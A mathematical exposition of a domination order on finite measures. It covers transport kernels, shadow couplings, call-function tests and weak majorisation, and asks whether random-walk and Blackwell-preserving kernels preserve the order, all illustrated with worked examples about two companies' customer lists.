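For measures with finitely many outcomes, the linear program for the increasing convex order needs only one change: the weight arriving at an outcome of μ may be less than μ has there. Let λ have weight λᵢ at xᵢ and μ have weight μⱼ at yⱼ, and let πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the weight that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. Then μ dominates λ exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies

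Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = λᵢ for every i,

Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ μⱼ for every j,

Σⱼ πᵢⱼ yⱼ ≥ λᵢxᵢ for every i.

The first line requires all of λ to move somewhere. The second keeps the result inside μ. The third requires the average destination of the weight at xᵢ to be at least xᵢ. The route through 0.5 and 0.75 gives this solution:

| From | To 0.2 | To 0.5 | To 1 | Row sum | Average destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
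| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Room in μ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |

Any solution of the program gives an upward kernel and a mean-preserving kernel. The upward kernel sends each xᵢ to the average destination of its row, which is at least xᵢ. The mean-preserving kernel then spreads the weight at that average over the row's destinations in the same proportions as the row. If two rows have the same average destination, it uses the weighted average of their proportions. Conversely, an upward kernel followed by a mean-preserving one gives a table that satisfies the third line, as it did for the increasing convex order.

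The older orders change these constraints as follows:

| Order | Weight arriving at yⱼ | Condition on the weight leaving xᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | at most μⱼ | average destination at least xᵢ |
| First-order dominance | at most μⱼ | none of it goes below xᵢ |
| Increasing convex order | exactly μⱼ | average destination at least xᵢ |
| Blackwell order | exactly μⱼ | average destination exactly xᵢ |
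| Extended convex order | at most μⱼ | average destination exactly xᵢ |

If λ and μ have equal mass, the distinction in the middle column disappears, because the column sums add up to the total mass of μ and so none of them can be less than the corresponding mass of μ.

A ranked pair usually has many solutions, such as the two already shown for λ and μ. Su and colleagues report a result by Müller and Rüschendorf that, for the increasing convex order, the kernel can always be chosen so that a higher starting point has a first-order higher distribution of destinations. The same holds for domination, because λ and the sub-measure it turns into have equal mass. The kernel in the table above has this property, since it sends all the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 and splits the weight from 0.6 between 0.5 and 1.

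The program can also find the largest number t at which μ still dominates tλ, which here is 17/12, or about 1.42. At that size tλ has mass 0.567, and the best 0.567 of μ consists of all the weight at 1 and 0.5, plus a weight of 0.167 at 0.2. Its mean is exactly 0.5, the mean of λ, and any larger part of μ would have a mean below 0.5. So the second company's list would still dominate if the first company had 40% more customers in the same proportions, but not if it had 50% more.

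With n outcomes in λ and k in μ, the program has nk unknowns and 2n + k constraints. Here that is 6 unknowns and 7 constraints, but with a thousand outcomes in each measure it is a million unknowns and 3,000 constraints. If the program has no solution, μ doesn't dominate λ. Comparing call functions also shows whether μ dominates λ, without a search.

### Placing one outcome at a time

Building the kernel by hand, taking the outcomes of λ in turn and giving each a part of μ that is good enough, can fail if an early outcome gets a better part than it needs. Suppose we start with the 200 customers at 0.4 and match them with the best 0.2 of μ, half at 1 and half at 0.5. The rest of μ lies at 0.5 or below, so none of it is good enough for the customers at 0.6, although μ dominates λ. *A potential-based construction of the increasing supermartingale coupling* (2021) gives an example of the same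 failure for the mirrored relation.

The remedy is to give each outcome no more than it needs. Beiglböck and Juillet call the resulting part of μ the shadow, and Nutz and Stebegg extend it to the case where the mean may change. For domination, the procedure is:

1. Sort the weight of μ by outcome.
2. Take any outcome x of λ. Consider the blocks of consecutive weight in μ that have the same mass as the weight at x and a mean of at least x.
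3. Match x with the block that has the lowest mean, and remove that block from μ.
4. Repeat with the next outcome of λ and what is left of μ.

If we start with 0.6, the lowest suitable block has weight 0.16 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 1. The block for 0.4 then has about 0.067 at 0.2 and 0.133 at 0.5. The means are exactly 0.6 and 0.4, so this is the kernel that moves nothing up. If μ has no weight at 0.2 and we start with 0.4, no block has a mean as low as 0.4, and the lowest one lies entirely at 0.5. The block for 0.6 then has the remaining 0.1 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. This is again the route through 0.5 and 0.75.

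*A potential-based construction of the increasing supermartingale coupling* states (again in mirror image) that after the shadow of one part of the smaller measure is removed from the larger measure, what remains of the larger measure still dominates the rest of the smaller one. This makes the procedure reliable, because if there is no suitable block left for some outcome, μ didn't dominate λ to begin with.

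### Moving up first or spreading first

The definition moves λ up and then spreads it. Arieli and colleagues later write the kernels in the reverse order, so that the spread comes first, when they prove that a sender whose beliefs follow a random walk does at least as well with a dominating measure. The 2024 version has the same reversal.

Two given kernels can't simply be swapped. In the example, the mean-preserving kernel splits only the weight at 0.75. λ has no weight there, so applying this kernel first does nothing. The upward kernel then leaves weight 0.2 at each of 0.5 and 0.75. This isn't a sub-measure of μ, because μ has no weight at 0.75.

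But whenever one order of steps works, some other pair of kernels works in the opposite order. As with the increasing convex order, both sequences amount to the same thing, a single kernel whose average destination m(x) is never below x. To spread first and stay within [0, 1], multiply every destination of x by x/m(x). This lowers the average to x, which makes the kernel mean-preserving, and an upward kernel can then restore the original destinations. In the example the factor is 0.8 for both outcomes:

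- The mean-preserving kernel leaves 0.4 in place and splits 0.6 equally between 0.4 and 0.8.
- The upward kernel moves 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 1.

The result is again 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1, so a measure that dominates λ under one reading also dominates it under the other. The proof requires only that the combined step preserves mass and never lowers the mean of any part of the measure, which is true in either order.

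Random walks stay on a fixed grid of outcomes, and the upward move in the example goes to 0.75, which may not be on the grid. The weight can then go to the two neighbouring grid points instead, in proportions that give the same mean. If these points are 0.6 and 1, the upward kernel leaves 5/8 of the weight at 0.6 and moves 3/8 to 1. The mean-preserving kernel then sends 0.6 to 0.5 with probability 4/5 and to 1 with probability 1/5, so half of the weight ends at 0.5 and half at 1, as before.

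The single-kernel description also shows that domination is a partial order. Suppose μ dominates λ and a third measure dominates μ. Applying the two kernels in turn takes λ into a sub-measure of the third measure, and the average destination is still never below the starting point, so the third measure dominates λ. If two measures dominate each other, they have equal mass and each is above the other in the increasing convex order, so they are equal.

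## Testing domination without searching for kernels

The linear program for domination finds the kernels, but it can be very large. To find out only whether μ dominates λ, we can compare their masses and their call functions. For a measure of any mass, the call function is C_λ(t) = ∫ max(x − t, 0) dλ(x), without rescaling. For two measures on [0, 1], the following are equivalent:

1. μ dominates λ.
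2. Every non-negative increasing convex function has at least as large an integral under μ as under λ.
3. |λ| ≤ |μ|, and C_λ(t) ≤ C_μ(t) for every t in [0, 1].

If the masses are equal, adding a constant to a function changes both integrals by the same amount. Requiring the functions to be non-negative then makes no difference, and condition 2 becomes the definition of the increasing convex order. Arieli and colleagues write that domination "seems to extend" that order to measures in general, and the equivalence above confirms that it does.

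The two companies' customer lists are an easy first case. λ has weight 0.2 at each of 0.4 and 0.6, and μ has weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 at 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The masses are 0.4 and 0.8, and the call functions are:

| t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_λ(t) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| C_μ(t) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

So μ dominates λ. The columns for 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the outcomes of μ, would have been enough, for the same reason as when the masses are equal. The argument differs only below the lowest outcome of μ, where the mass condition is needed because C_μ grows at rate |μ| as t falls, while C_λ grows at a rate of at most |λ|.

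The same numbers give the largest multiple of λ that μ dominates. The factor can be at most 0.8/0.4 = 2 by the mass condition, 0.17/0.12 = 17/12 by the column for 0.2, and 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 by the column for 0.5. The largest possible factor is the smallest of these bounds, 17/12, which matches the answer from the linear program.

### Proof of the test

Condition 1 implies condition 2 because none of the three steps in the definition of domination lowers the integral of a non-negative increasing convex function f. Moving weight up doesn't lower it, because f is increasing. Spreading weight out without changing its mean doesn't lower it, because f is convex. The result is a sub-measure φ of μ, and ∫ f dφ ≤ ∫ f dμ because f is non-negative.

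Condition 2 implies condition 3 because the constant 1 and the functions max(x − t, 0) are all non-negative, increasing and convex.

The remaining step is from condition 3 to condition 1. Let τ be the top portion of μ with mass |λ|, and let q be its lowest outcome. τ contains all of μ's weight above q and as much of the weight at q as it needs. We can show that C_λ(t) ≤ C_τ(t) for every t:

- For t ≥ q, only weight above q matters, and there τ and μ are the same. So C_τ(t) = C_μ(t) ≥ C_λ(t).
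- For t < q, every outcome x satisfies max(x − t, 0) ≤ (q − t) + max(x − q, 0). If x is at least q, the two sides are equal. If x is below q, the right side is q − t, which is larger than x − t and larger than 0. Integrating against λ gives C_λ(t) ≤ |λ|(q − t) + C_λ(q). For τ, all of whose weight is at q or above, the same calculation gives an equality, C_τ(t) = |λ|(q − t) + C_τ(q). Since C_λ(q) ≤ C_τ(q), it follows that C_λ(t) ≤ C_τ(t).

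λ and τ have equal mass and ordered call functions, so τ is above λ in the increasing convex order. The construction for that order, which raises low outcomes to a floor and then spreads the result, gives an upward kernel and a mean-preserving kernel that together turn λ into τ. Since τ is a sub-measure of μ, μ dominates λ.

For the two companies, q is 0.5 and τ has weight 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. The mean of τ, 0.625, is above both outcomes of λ, so it is the floor. The upward kernel moves all of λ to 0.625, and the mean-preserving kernel then sends three quarters of that mass to 0.5 and one quarter to 1.

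Nutz and Stebegg prove a mirror image of this step for all the functions at once, by the same argument Juillet uses for first-order dominance. The argument also works here because max(f − f(q), 0) is non-negative, increasing and convex whenever f is increasing and convex, so condition 2 applies to it.

On [0, 1] there is a shorter proof. Adding the missing weight to λ at 0, as before, doesn't change C_λ(t) for any t in [0, 1], so condition 3 is the ordinary call-function test applied to μ and the enlarged λ. The proof with the top portion is longer, but it also works on the whole real line, where there is no worst outcome to put the missing weight on. To enlarge λ there, we can add μ − τ, the rest of μ. Since τ is above λ, μ = τ + (μ − τ) is above λ + (μ − τ).

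### When the test fails

If C_λ(t) > C_μ(t) for some t, then max(x − t, 0) has a larger integral under λ than under μ, so no kernels can exist. Take the earlier variation in which the first company's 200 customers at 0.6 are at 0.8 instead. Then C_λ(0.5) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, while C_μ(0.5) is still 0.05, so the function max(x − 0.5, 0) rules out any kernels. If approaching a customer costs 0.5, and each customer whom the product suits brings in 1, the first company's expected profit is 60 and the second's is 50.

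The inequality fails only for t between 0.45 and 0.6. Someone who checked just the outcomes of λ would miss this:

| t | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_λ(t) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C_μ(t) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The mass condition can fail by itself. Let λ have weight 1 at 0.1, and let μ have weight 0.5 at 1. Then C_λ(t) = max(0.1 − t, 0) and C_μ(t) = 0.5(1 − t), so C_μ(t) ≥ C_λ(t) for every t in [0, 1]. But domination fails because kernels preserve mass and λ has more mass than μ. The constant function 1 violates the integral inequality, since its integral is 1 under λ and 0.5 under μ.

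If t could be negative, the call functions would also show this, since at t = −1 they are 1.1 and 1. For t ≤ 0, each call function equals its value at 0 plus |t| times the mass, so the measure with more mass has the larger call function when t is sufficiently negative. The mass condition therefore replaces the comparisons at negative t.

### What follows from the test

Domination is a partial order, which we already knew from the kernels but is easier to see from the test. If μ dominates λ and a third measure dominates μ, then the mass and the call function both increase at each step, so the third measure dominates λ. If λ and μ dominate each other, they have equal masses and equal call functions. The slope of C_λ just to the right of t is minus the weight that λ has above t. Since the call functions are equal on [0, 1], λ and μ have the same weight above every t. Their masses are also equal,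 so they have the same weight at 0, and therefore λ = μ.

If μ dominates λ and μ′ dominates λ′, then μ + μ′ also dominates λ + λ′, because adding measures adds their masses and call functions. Arieli and colleagues prove this for measures on a grid by averaging the two upward kernels at each point, weighted by each measure's mass there, and then averaging the mean-preserving kernels the same way. Their proof takes more work but constructs the combined kernels.

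Conversely, if μ + ν dominates λ + ν, then μ dominates λ, because the shared terms |ν| and C_ν(t) cancel from the inequalities. Suppose each company acquires a further list of customers, and the two new lists have the same distribution of estimates. Then one company's combined list dominates the other's exactly when its original list did. The converse is harder to see from kernels because a kernel from λ + ν to a part of μ + ν may move weight from λ into ν and from ν into μ.

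### Comparing sums of the largest values

When all the weights are equal, the test reduces to comparing two sorted lists. Suppose λ has n atoms, each of weight w, at a₁ ≥ … ≥ aₙ, and μ has m ≥ n atoms of the same weight at b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₘ. An atom is a single point with positive weight, and several atoms may lie at the same outcome. Then μ dominates λ exactly when

a₁ + … + aₖ ≤ b₁ + … + bₖ for every k from 1 to n.

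This relation is known as weak majorisation. It is usually defined for lists of the same length, but we can pad the shorter list with zeros. Beyond n, the total for λ then stays the same and the total for μ can't fall, so it is enough to check the totals up to n.

To prove that domination implies these inequalities, use the call functions at t = bₖ. Dividing by w,

(a₁ − bₖ) + … + (aₖ − bₖ) ≤ C_λ(bₖ)/w ≤ C_μ(bₖ)/w = (b₁ − bₖ) + … + (bₖ − bₖ),

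and adding k·bₖ to both ends gives the result. In the other direction, fix t and let k be the number of aᵢ above t. Then C_λ(t)/w is a₁ + … + aₖ − kt, which is at most b₁ + … + bₖ − kt, and this is at most C_μ(t)/w.

If we count the companies' customers in hundreds, the list for λ is 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and the list for μ is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2.

| Number of largest values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
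|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for λ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Total for μ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total for λ with 0.8 in place of 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |

The last row is larger than the row for μ only for the best two customers, where 1.6 exceeds 1.5. Comparing the rows for the best one, three or four customers would not have revealed the failure.

If the lists have the same length and total, weak majorisation becomes majorisation, the relation for which Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved that a table of shares exists. For measures with unequal weights, μ dominates λ exactly when |λ| ≤ |μ| and, for every mass m up to |λ|, the mean of the top portion of mass m is no higher in λ than in μ.

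### The mirror image, and whether weight has to move up

Nutz and Stebegg call the mirror image of domination the positive-convex-decreasing order. One measure is below another in this order if the integral of every non-negative, convex, decreasing function is no larger under the first than under the second. This order suits processes that tend to drift down, whereas domination suits a seller who wants high values.

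Their counterpart of the call function is the put function P_λ(t) = ∫ max(t − x, 0) dλ(x). Bayraktar, Deng and Norgilas (2022), in *Supermartingale Shadow Couplings*, state how the two are related:

C_λ(t) − P_λ(t) = ∫ x dλ − |λ|t.

As in the convex order, it doesn't matter which functions we compare if the masses and means are equal, but it does if the masses differ. For instance, a measure with weight 0.5 at 1 dominates one with weight 0.1 at 0.5, but its put function at t = 1 is smaller (0 versus 0.05).

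When domination ranks a pair, put functions also determine whether λ can spread into μ without moving up at all. *A potential-based construction of the increasing supermartingale coupling*, by the same three authors, shows, again in mirror image, that this is possible exactly when P_λ(t) ≤ P_μ(t) for every t as well. The original two companies meet this condition. Now suppose that the second company keeps only a weight w of its customers at 0.2. At t = 0.5 the put functions are 0.02 for λ and 0.3w for μ, so w must be at least 1/15. The other values of t require less. The company must therefore keep at least 67 of the 400 customers at 0.2 for λ to spread into μ without moving up.

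If it has fewer, λ has to rise, and the smallest possible increase in ∫ x dλ is the largest value of P_λ(t) − P_μ(t), the difference between the put functions. With 50 customers left at 0.2, this value is 0.01, at t = 1. The product is expected to suit 200 customers in λ, and at least 210 in any part of the second list that λ can turn into.

### The highest and lowest parts of μ that λ can become

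When μ dominates λ, there may be many sub-measures of μ that λ can turn into. The highest of these in the increasing convex order is the top portion τ, because no other sub-measure of μ with the same mass has more weight at the upper end. The lowest is the shadow, constructed earlier by giving each outcome of λ a part of μ no better than necessary.

For the two companies they are:

| | Weight at 0.2 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 1 | Mean |
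|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 1/15 | 22/75 | 1/25 | 0.5 |
| Left in μ after removing the shadow | 1/3 | 1/150 | 3/50 | 0.325 |
| Top portion | 0 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0.625 |
| Left in μ after removing the top portion | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The top portion is easier to find than the shadow, and it is enough for testing domination. But it uses up the highest part of μ, while the shadow leaves the highest possible remainder, which matters if more weight has to fit inside μ later. Removing the shadow leaves 60 customers at 1, whereas removing the top portion leaves none above 0.2.

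Two sub-measures of μ that λ can turn into may be unranked, so the existence of a lowest part needs proof. Nutz and Stebegg show that for any two such sub-measures there is a third below both. Its call function is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds the minimum of the other two call functions. A compactness argument then gives a single such sub-measure below all the others.

When all of λ lies at one outcome, its shadow is a single block of consecutive weight in μ. Nutz and Stebegg show that this block has the lowest variance of any sub-measure of μ with the same mass and mean. The block for the 200 customers at 0.6 has weight 0.16 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 1, with variance 0.04. Putting weight 0.1 at each of 0.2 and 1 gives the same mass and mean, but a variance of 0.16.

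If λ = λ₁ + λ₂, the shadow of λ is the shadow of λ₁ plus the shadow of λ₂ in what is left of μ after removing the first shadow. The total doesn't depend on which part we place first, although the kernel may. Suppose the second company has no customers at 0.2. If we place the weight at 0.4 first, all of it moves to 0.5. If we place the weight at 0.6 first, the weight at 0.4 splits, with 0.14 moving to 0.5 and 0.06 to 1. Nutz and Stebegg use the two most natural orders, from the lowest outcome up and from the highest down, to pick out two standard kernels from the many that connect a ranked pair.

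Shadows don't combine as simply along a chain of measures. An example in *A potential-based construction of the increasing supermartingale coupling*, moved here to [0, 1], has three measures:

- λ has weight 1/3 at 0.5.
- ν has weight 1/3 at each of 0 and 1.
- μ has weight 1/3 at each of 0, 0.5 and 1.

Each measure dominates the one before it, and the shadow of ν in μ is ν itself. The shadow of λ in ν has weight 1/6 at each of 0 and 1, but the shadow of λ in μ is λ, because λ is already a sub-measure of μ. Going through ν therefore spreads λ more than necessary. The two-stage route gives the right shadow if λ is a sub-measure of ν.

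### A formula for the shadow

The shadow also has an explicit formula, which Bayraktar, Deng and Norgilas prove in *A potential-based construction of the increasing supermartingale coupling* using put functions. In terms of call functions, it is

C_η = C_μ − conv(C_μ − C_λ),

where η is the shadow and conv(g), the convex hull of g, is the largest convex function that is nowhere above g.

To see why, let η be any measure with the same mass as λ. If η fits inside μ, then μ − η is a measure, so its call function C_μ − C_η is convex. If η is above λ, then C_η ≥ C_λ, so C_μ − C_η is at most C_μ − C_λ. Making η as low as possible makes C_μ − C_η as large as possible, and the largest convex function that is at most C_μ − C_λ is the convex hull of C_μ − C_λ.

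We also need C_μ − conv(C_μ − C_λ) to be convex, because the call function of any measure is convex. Where the hull touches C_μ − C_λ, this function equals C_λ. On each interval where the hull lies strictly below C_μ − C_λ, the hull is a straight line, so the function is C_μ minus that line. Both pieces are convex, and the proof shows that the function remains convex where they join. On any open interval where the hull is straight, the shadow equals μ.

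For the two companies:

| t | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_μ(t) − C_λ(t) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Convex hull | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0 |

The hull has slope −2/5 up to 0.2, −1/15 from there to 0.5, −3/50 from there to 1, and 0 afterwards. The slopes rise, so it is convex. Each increase in slope is the weight left over at that outcome, and subtracting it from the weight of μ gives the shadow:

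- At 0.2, the increase is 2/5 − 1/15 = 1/3, and the shadow has 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15.
- At 0.5, the increase is 1/15 − 3/50 = 1/150, and the shadow has 3/10 − 1/150 = 22/75.
- At 1, the increase is 3/50, and the shadow has 1/10 − 3/50 = 1/25.

These weights add up to 0.4, the mass of λ. The integral of x is 1/75 + 11/75 + 3/75 = 0.2, the same as for λ, so the mean is 0.5 for both and no upward shift in the mean was needed.

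The hull has to cover all real t, including negative values. Suppose the second company has no customers at 0.2, so that the masses are equal. Then C_μ − C_λ is 0.05 for every t up to 0.4 and 0 from 1 onwards. A convex function that stays at or below this on the whole line can't slope down anywhere, because it would rise above 0.05 far enough to the left. The hull is therefore 0, and the shadow is all of μ, as it must be when the masses are equal. A hull taken only over [0, 1] would slope down from 0.05 to 0 and give the wrong shadow.

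Surprisingly, the same formula holds for Beiglböck and Juillet's original shadow, which keeps the mean fixed. Beiglböck and colleagues had already found it in *The potential of the shadow measure* (2022). When λ can spread into μ without moving up, as with the two companies, the two shadows are equal.

In practice, the weights in λ and μ are often estimates, but small errors in them can't change the shadow much. Juillet proved this for a fixed mean, and Bayraktar and colleagues extended the result to the case where the mean may change.

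## Whether dominance survives a further random step

Suppose μ dominates λ, and more information arrives before anyone acts. The information changes the estimates in both measures by the same kernel σ, giving σ∘μ and σ∘λ. Arieli and colleagues need to know whether σ∘μ still dominates σ∘λ because their sender's beliefs move again after every round of persuasion.

### A general check

For a function f, let σf be the function whose value at x is the average of f after one step from x:

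(σf)(x) = ∫ f dσ(x).

Averaging over the step first and the starting point second gives

∫ f d(σ∘μ) = ∫ σf dμ,

and the same holds for λ. Now suppose that σf belongs to the class that defines the order whenever f does. Since μ is above λ today, ∫ σf dλ ≤ ∫ σf dμ, which means that ∫ f d(σ∘λ) ≤ ∫ f d(σ∘μ). This holds for every f in the class, so σ∘μ is above σ∘λ.

Mosler and Scarsini state this check for rules that send each outcome x to a single point h(x), so that σf(x) = f(h(x)). They also show that adding independent noise preserves an order if every function in its class stays in the class when shifted left or right. All four orders on the real line meet this condition.

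Other kernels preserve only some of the orders. Let the next value be ρx + Z, where Z is independent noise. Then σf(x) = E[f(ρx + Z)], which is convex whenever f is, so the step preserves the convex order for every ρ. If ρ is negative, σf is decreasing whenever f is increasing, so the step reverses first-order dominance. If ρ is at least 0, the step preserves both first-order dominance and the increasing convex order. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes the first-order result for a version of this process with finitely many states.

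If two kernels each preserve an order, then applying one after the other also preserves it. It is therefore enough to check each step of a long process separately.

### How first-order dominance fails

On a scale with two outcomes, let α be the probability of moving from low to high and β the probability of moving from high to low. The probability of being high after the step is α from low and 1 − β from high. The step therefore preserves first-order dominance exactly when α + β ≤ 1, a condition that *Dynamic Programming* sets as an exercise. With α = β = 0.8, the probability of ending high is 0.8 from low and 0.2 from high, so the step does not preserve dominance.

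With more outcomes, we have to check every upper set. *Realizable monotonicity for continuous-time Markov processes* (2016) gives the criterion for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. First-order dominance survives exactly when the probability of landing in each upper set never falls as the starting state rises.

A random walk on a grid can fail this criterion. From each interior point, the walk moves to one of the two neighbouring points, with probabilities that preserve the mean, and at the end points it stays put. On the grid {0, 0.4, 0.5, 1}:

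- From 0.4, it moves up to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and down to 0 with probability 0.2.
- From 0.5, it moves up to 1 with probability 1/6 and down to 0.4 with probability 5/6.

Let λ have weight 1 at 0.4 and μ weight 1 at 0.5. Before the step, μ is above λ in the first-order sense. After it, the measures compare as follows:

| x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail weight of σ∘λ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
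| Tail weight of σ∘μ | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Call function of σ∘λ | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Call function of σ∘μ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0 |

σ∘μ now has a smaller tail weight at 0.5 than σ∘λ, so first-order dominance fails. But the two measures have equal mass, and the call function of σ∘μ is everywhere at least as large as that of σ∘λ, so σ∘μ still dominates σ∘λ in the increasing convex order.

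The failure comes from the narrow gap between 0.4 and 0.5. The walk's probability of moving up from a point is the gap below it divided by the sum of the gaps on either side. First-order dominance survives exactly when this probability never falls from one interior point to the next. This means that b² ≥ ac for any three consecutive gaps a, b and c. Here the gaps are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so b² is 0.01, which is less than ac = 0.2.

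On an evenly spaced grid, a, b and c are equal and the condition holds. The probability of moving up is 1/2 at every interior point, so starting higher never makes the walk less likely to end above a given level. Removing a stretch of points from an even grid breaks the condition, because the walk then rarely moves up from the point just below the gap.

The failure also requires the two measures to occupy neighbouring points. If both lie on the same alternate points of the grid, any weight that an upward kernel moves must go up by at least two places. After one step of the walk, weight from the lower place can reach at most the point in between, and weight from the higher place can't fall below that point, so first-order dominance survives on any grid. Weight at the end points doesn't change this. Arieli and colleagues use domination because of this failure, but the walk in their main theorem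 on random walks starts at a single grid point, so it is always on alternate points, where the failure can't occur. Domination also survives when the measures occupy neighbouring points.

### Blackwell-preserving kernels

Arieli and colleagues call a mean-preserving kernel σ Blackwell-preserving if σ∘μ is above σ∘λ in the Blackwell order whenever μ is above λ. With such a kernel, if everyone prefers one signal to another today, they will still prefer to have had it after the kernel adds more information.

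It is enough to check this for two-point distributions. The kernel is Blackwell-preserving exactly when, for every two-point distribution μ with mean m, σ∘μ is above the distribution that σ produces from m alone. The proof by Arieli and colleagues uses the fact that every distribution with mean m is a mixture of two-point distributions with mean m. A mean-preserving spread therefore amounts to many two-point splits, and the kernel preserves the order for each of them.

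The general check leads to the same test. Suppose μ has weight α at y and 1 − α at z. The two-point condition requires, for every convex f,

(σf)(m) ≤ α(σf)(y) + (1 − α)(σf)(z), where m = αy + (1 − α)z.

This is the definition of convexity for σf. So a kernel is Blackwell-preserving exactly when averaging over it turns every convex function into a convex function.

#### Conditionally independent signals

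Suppose a product is either good or bad, and each person receives a signal whose distribution depends only on the product's quality, not on anything the person has already seen. Arieli and colleagues show that the resulting kernel is Blackwell-preserving. They compare someone who sees only the new signal with someone who also sees an earlier one. The second person knows everything the first knows, so the second's posterior is a mean-preserving spread of the first's.

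A direct calculation gives the same result. Let signal s have probability p₁ if the product is good and p₀ if it is bad. Someone who starts with belief x sees s with probability w(x) = xp₁ + (1 − x)p₀ and then has posterior xp₁/w(x). The contribution of s to (σf)(x) is

w(x) f(xp₁/w(x)).

At each point, a convex f equals the largest of the straight lines a + by that lie on or below it. Replacing f with one of these lines in the contribution of s gives a·w(x) + b·xp₁, which is linear in x. The contribution of s is therefore the maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and so is the sum of the contributions of all the signals.

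These kernels preserve first-order dominance too, because a higher initial belief makes favourable signals more likely and raises the posterior after each signal. Therefore no conditionally independent signal can produce the walk on {0, 0.4, 0.5, 1}.

#### Random walks on a grid

Random walks are Blackwell-preserving on every grid, including uneven ones. Take three grid points y < m < z, and let μ be the two-point distribution on y and z with mean m. One step from m leads to the neighbours of m, both of which lie in [y, z]. Splitting the weight at each neighbour between y and z gives μ, so μ is above the result of a step from m. Applying the walk σ to μ spreads it out, so σ∘μ is also above the result of a step from m.

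#### A kernel that fails

Arieli and colleagues also give a kernel that isn't Blackwell-preserving. It sends belief 1/2 to 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 unchanged. Suppose a doctor orders a decisive test only when two diagnoses seem equally likely. With no other information, her belief is 1/2, so she orders the test and becomes certain. If she first sees a weak clue that moves her belief to 1/4 or 3/4, she doesn't order the test and stays uncertain. The clue makes her better informed before the testing stage but less informed after it.

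For f(x) = x², the average after the step is 1/16 starting from 1/4, 1/2 starting from 1/2, and 9/16 starting from 3/4. The value at 1/2 is higher than 5/16, the average of the other two, so σf is not convex even though f is. The second signal is not conditionally independent of the first, because whether the doctor receives it depends on the result of the first.

### Why random walks preserve domination

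Arieli and colleagues prove that a random walk preserves domination by first treating weight at a single point and then adding up the results. They can add them up because domination carries over to sums of measures.

If κ is the upward kernel for λ and κ′ the one for λ′, they combine the two at each grid point x into

[λ(x)κ(x) + λ′(x)κ′(x)] / [λ(x) + λ′(x)].

For example, suppose λ has weight 0.1 at 0.4, which κ moves to 0.5, and λ′ has weight 0.3 at 0.4, which κ′ leaves in place. The combined kernel moves a quarter of the weight at 0.4 to 0.5 and leaves the rest. An average of upward kernels is upward. An average of distributions with mean x also has mean x, so the same formula combines the mean-preserving kernels, using each measure's weights after its upward move.

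Now suppose an upward kernel moves weight from x to y, and a mean-preserving kernel ρ then spreads it. We need to show that the measure produced by a random-walk step from x is dominated by the measure produced by starting at y, applying ρ and then taking a random-walk step.

- If y = x, only the spread remains, and the claim follows because the walk is Blackwell-preserving.
- If y > x, one step from x can't go past the next grid point, so it can't go past y. An upward kernel can therefore collect all the weight at y. Applying ρ and then the walk, which are both mean-preserving, gives the required result.

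If λ is at 0.4 and μ is at 0.5, the walk takes λ to 0 and 0.5. An upward kernel then moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and a step of the walk from 0.5 gives σ∘μ.

Adding over all starting points x and destinations y shows that σ∘φ dominates σ∘λ, where φ is the sub-measure of μ that λ turns into. Then σ∘μ also dominates σ∘λ, because σ∘φ is a sub-measure of σ∘μ.

### From random walks to every Blackwell-preserving kernel

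The case y > x depends on the walk moving only one place at a time. A signal that reveals the state can move a belief from 0.4 straight to 1, past y = 0.5, and the proof then fails. Arieli and colleagues prove that random walks preserve domination. The following derivation, which isn't in their paper, extends the result to every Blackwell-preserving kernel on [0, 1].

By the integral version of the domination test, we need to show that σf is non-negative, increasing and convex whenever f is.

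1. σf is non-negative, because it is an average of non-negative values.
2. σf is convex, because σ is Blackwell-preserving.
3. The only distribution on [0, 1] with mean 0 has all its weight at 0, so σ leaves 0 in place and (σf)(0) = f(0).
4. Since f is increasing, no average of its values is below f(0), so σf has its minimum at 0.
5. A convex function on [0, 1] with its minimum at 0 is increasing.

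So ∫ σf dλ ≤ ∫ σf dμ for every such f, and σ∘μ dominates σ∘λ.

On a finite grid, the lowest point takes the place of 0. On {0, 0.4, 0.5, 1}, averaging over the walk gives:

| f(x) | (σf)(0) | (σf)(0.4) | (σf)(0.5) | (σf)(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 1 |
| max(x − 0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| max(x − 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

The step function gives a function that decreases between 0.4 and 0.5, so first-order dominance fails. The other two give increasing convex functions, with slopes of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 in the second row and 0, 0.83 and 0.83 in the third.

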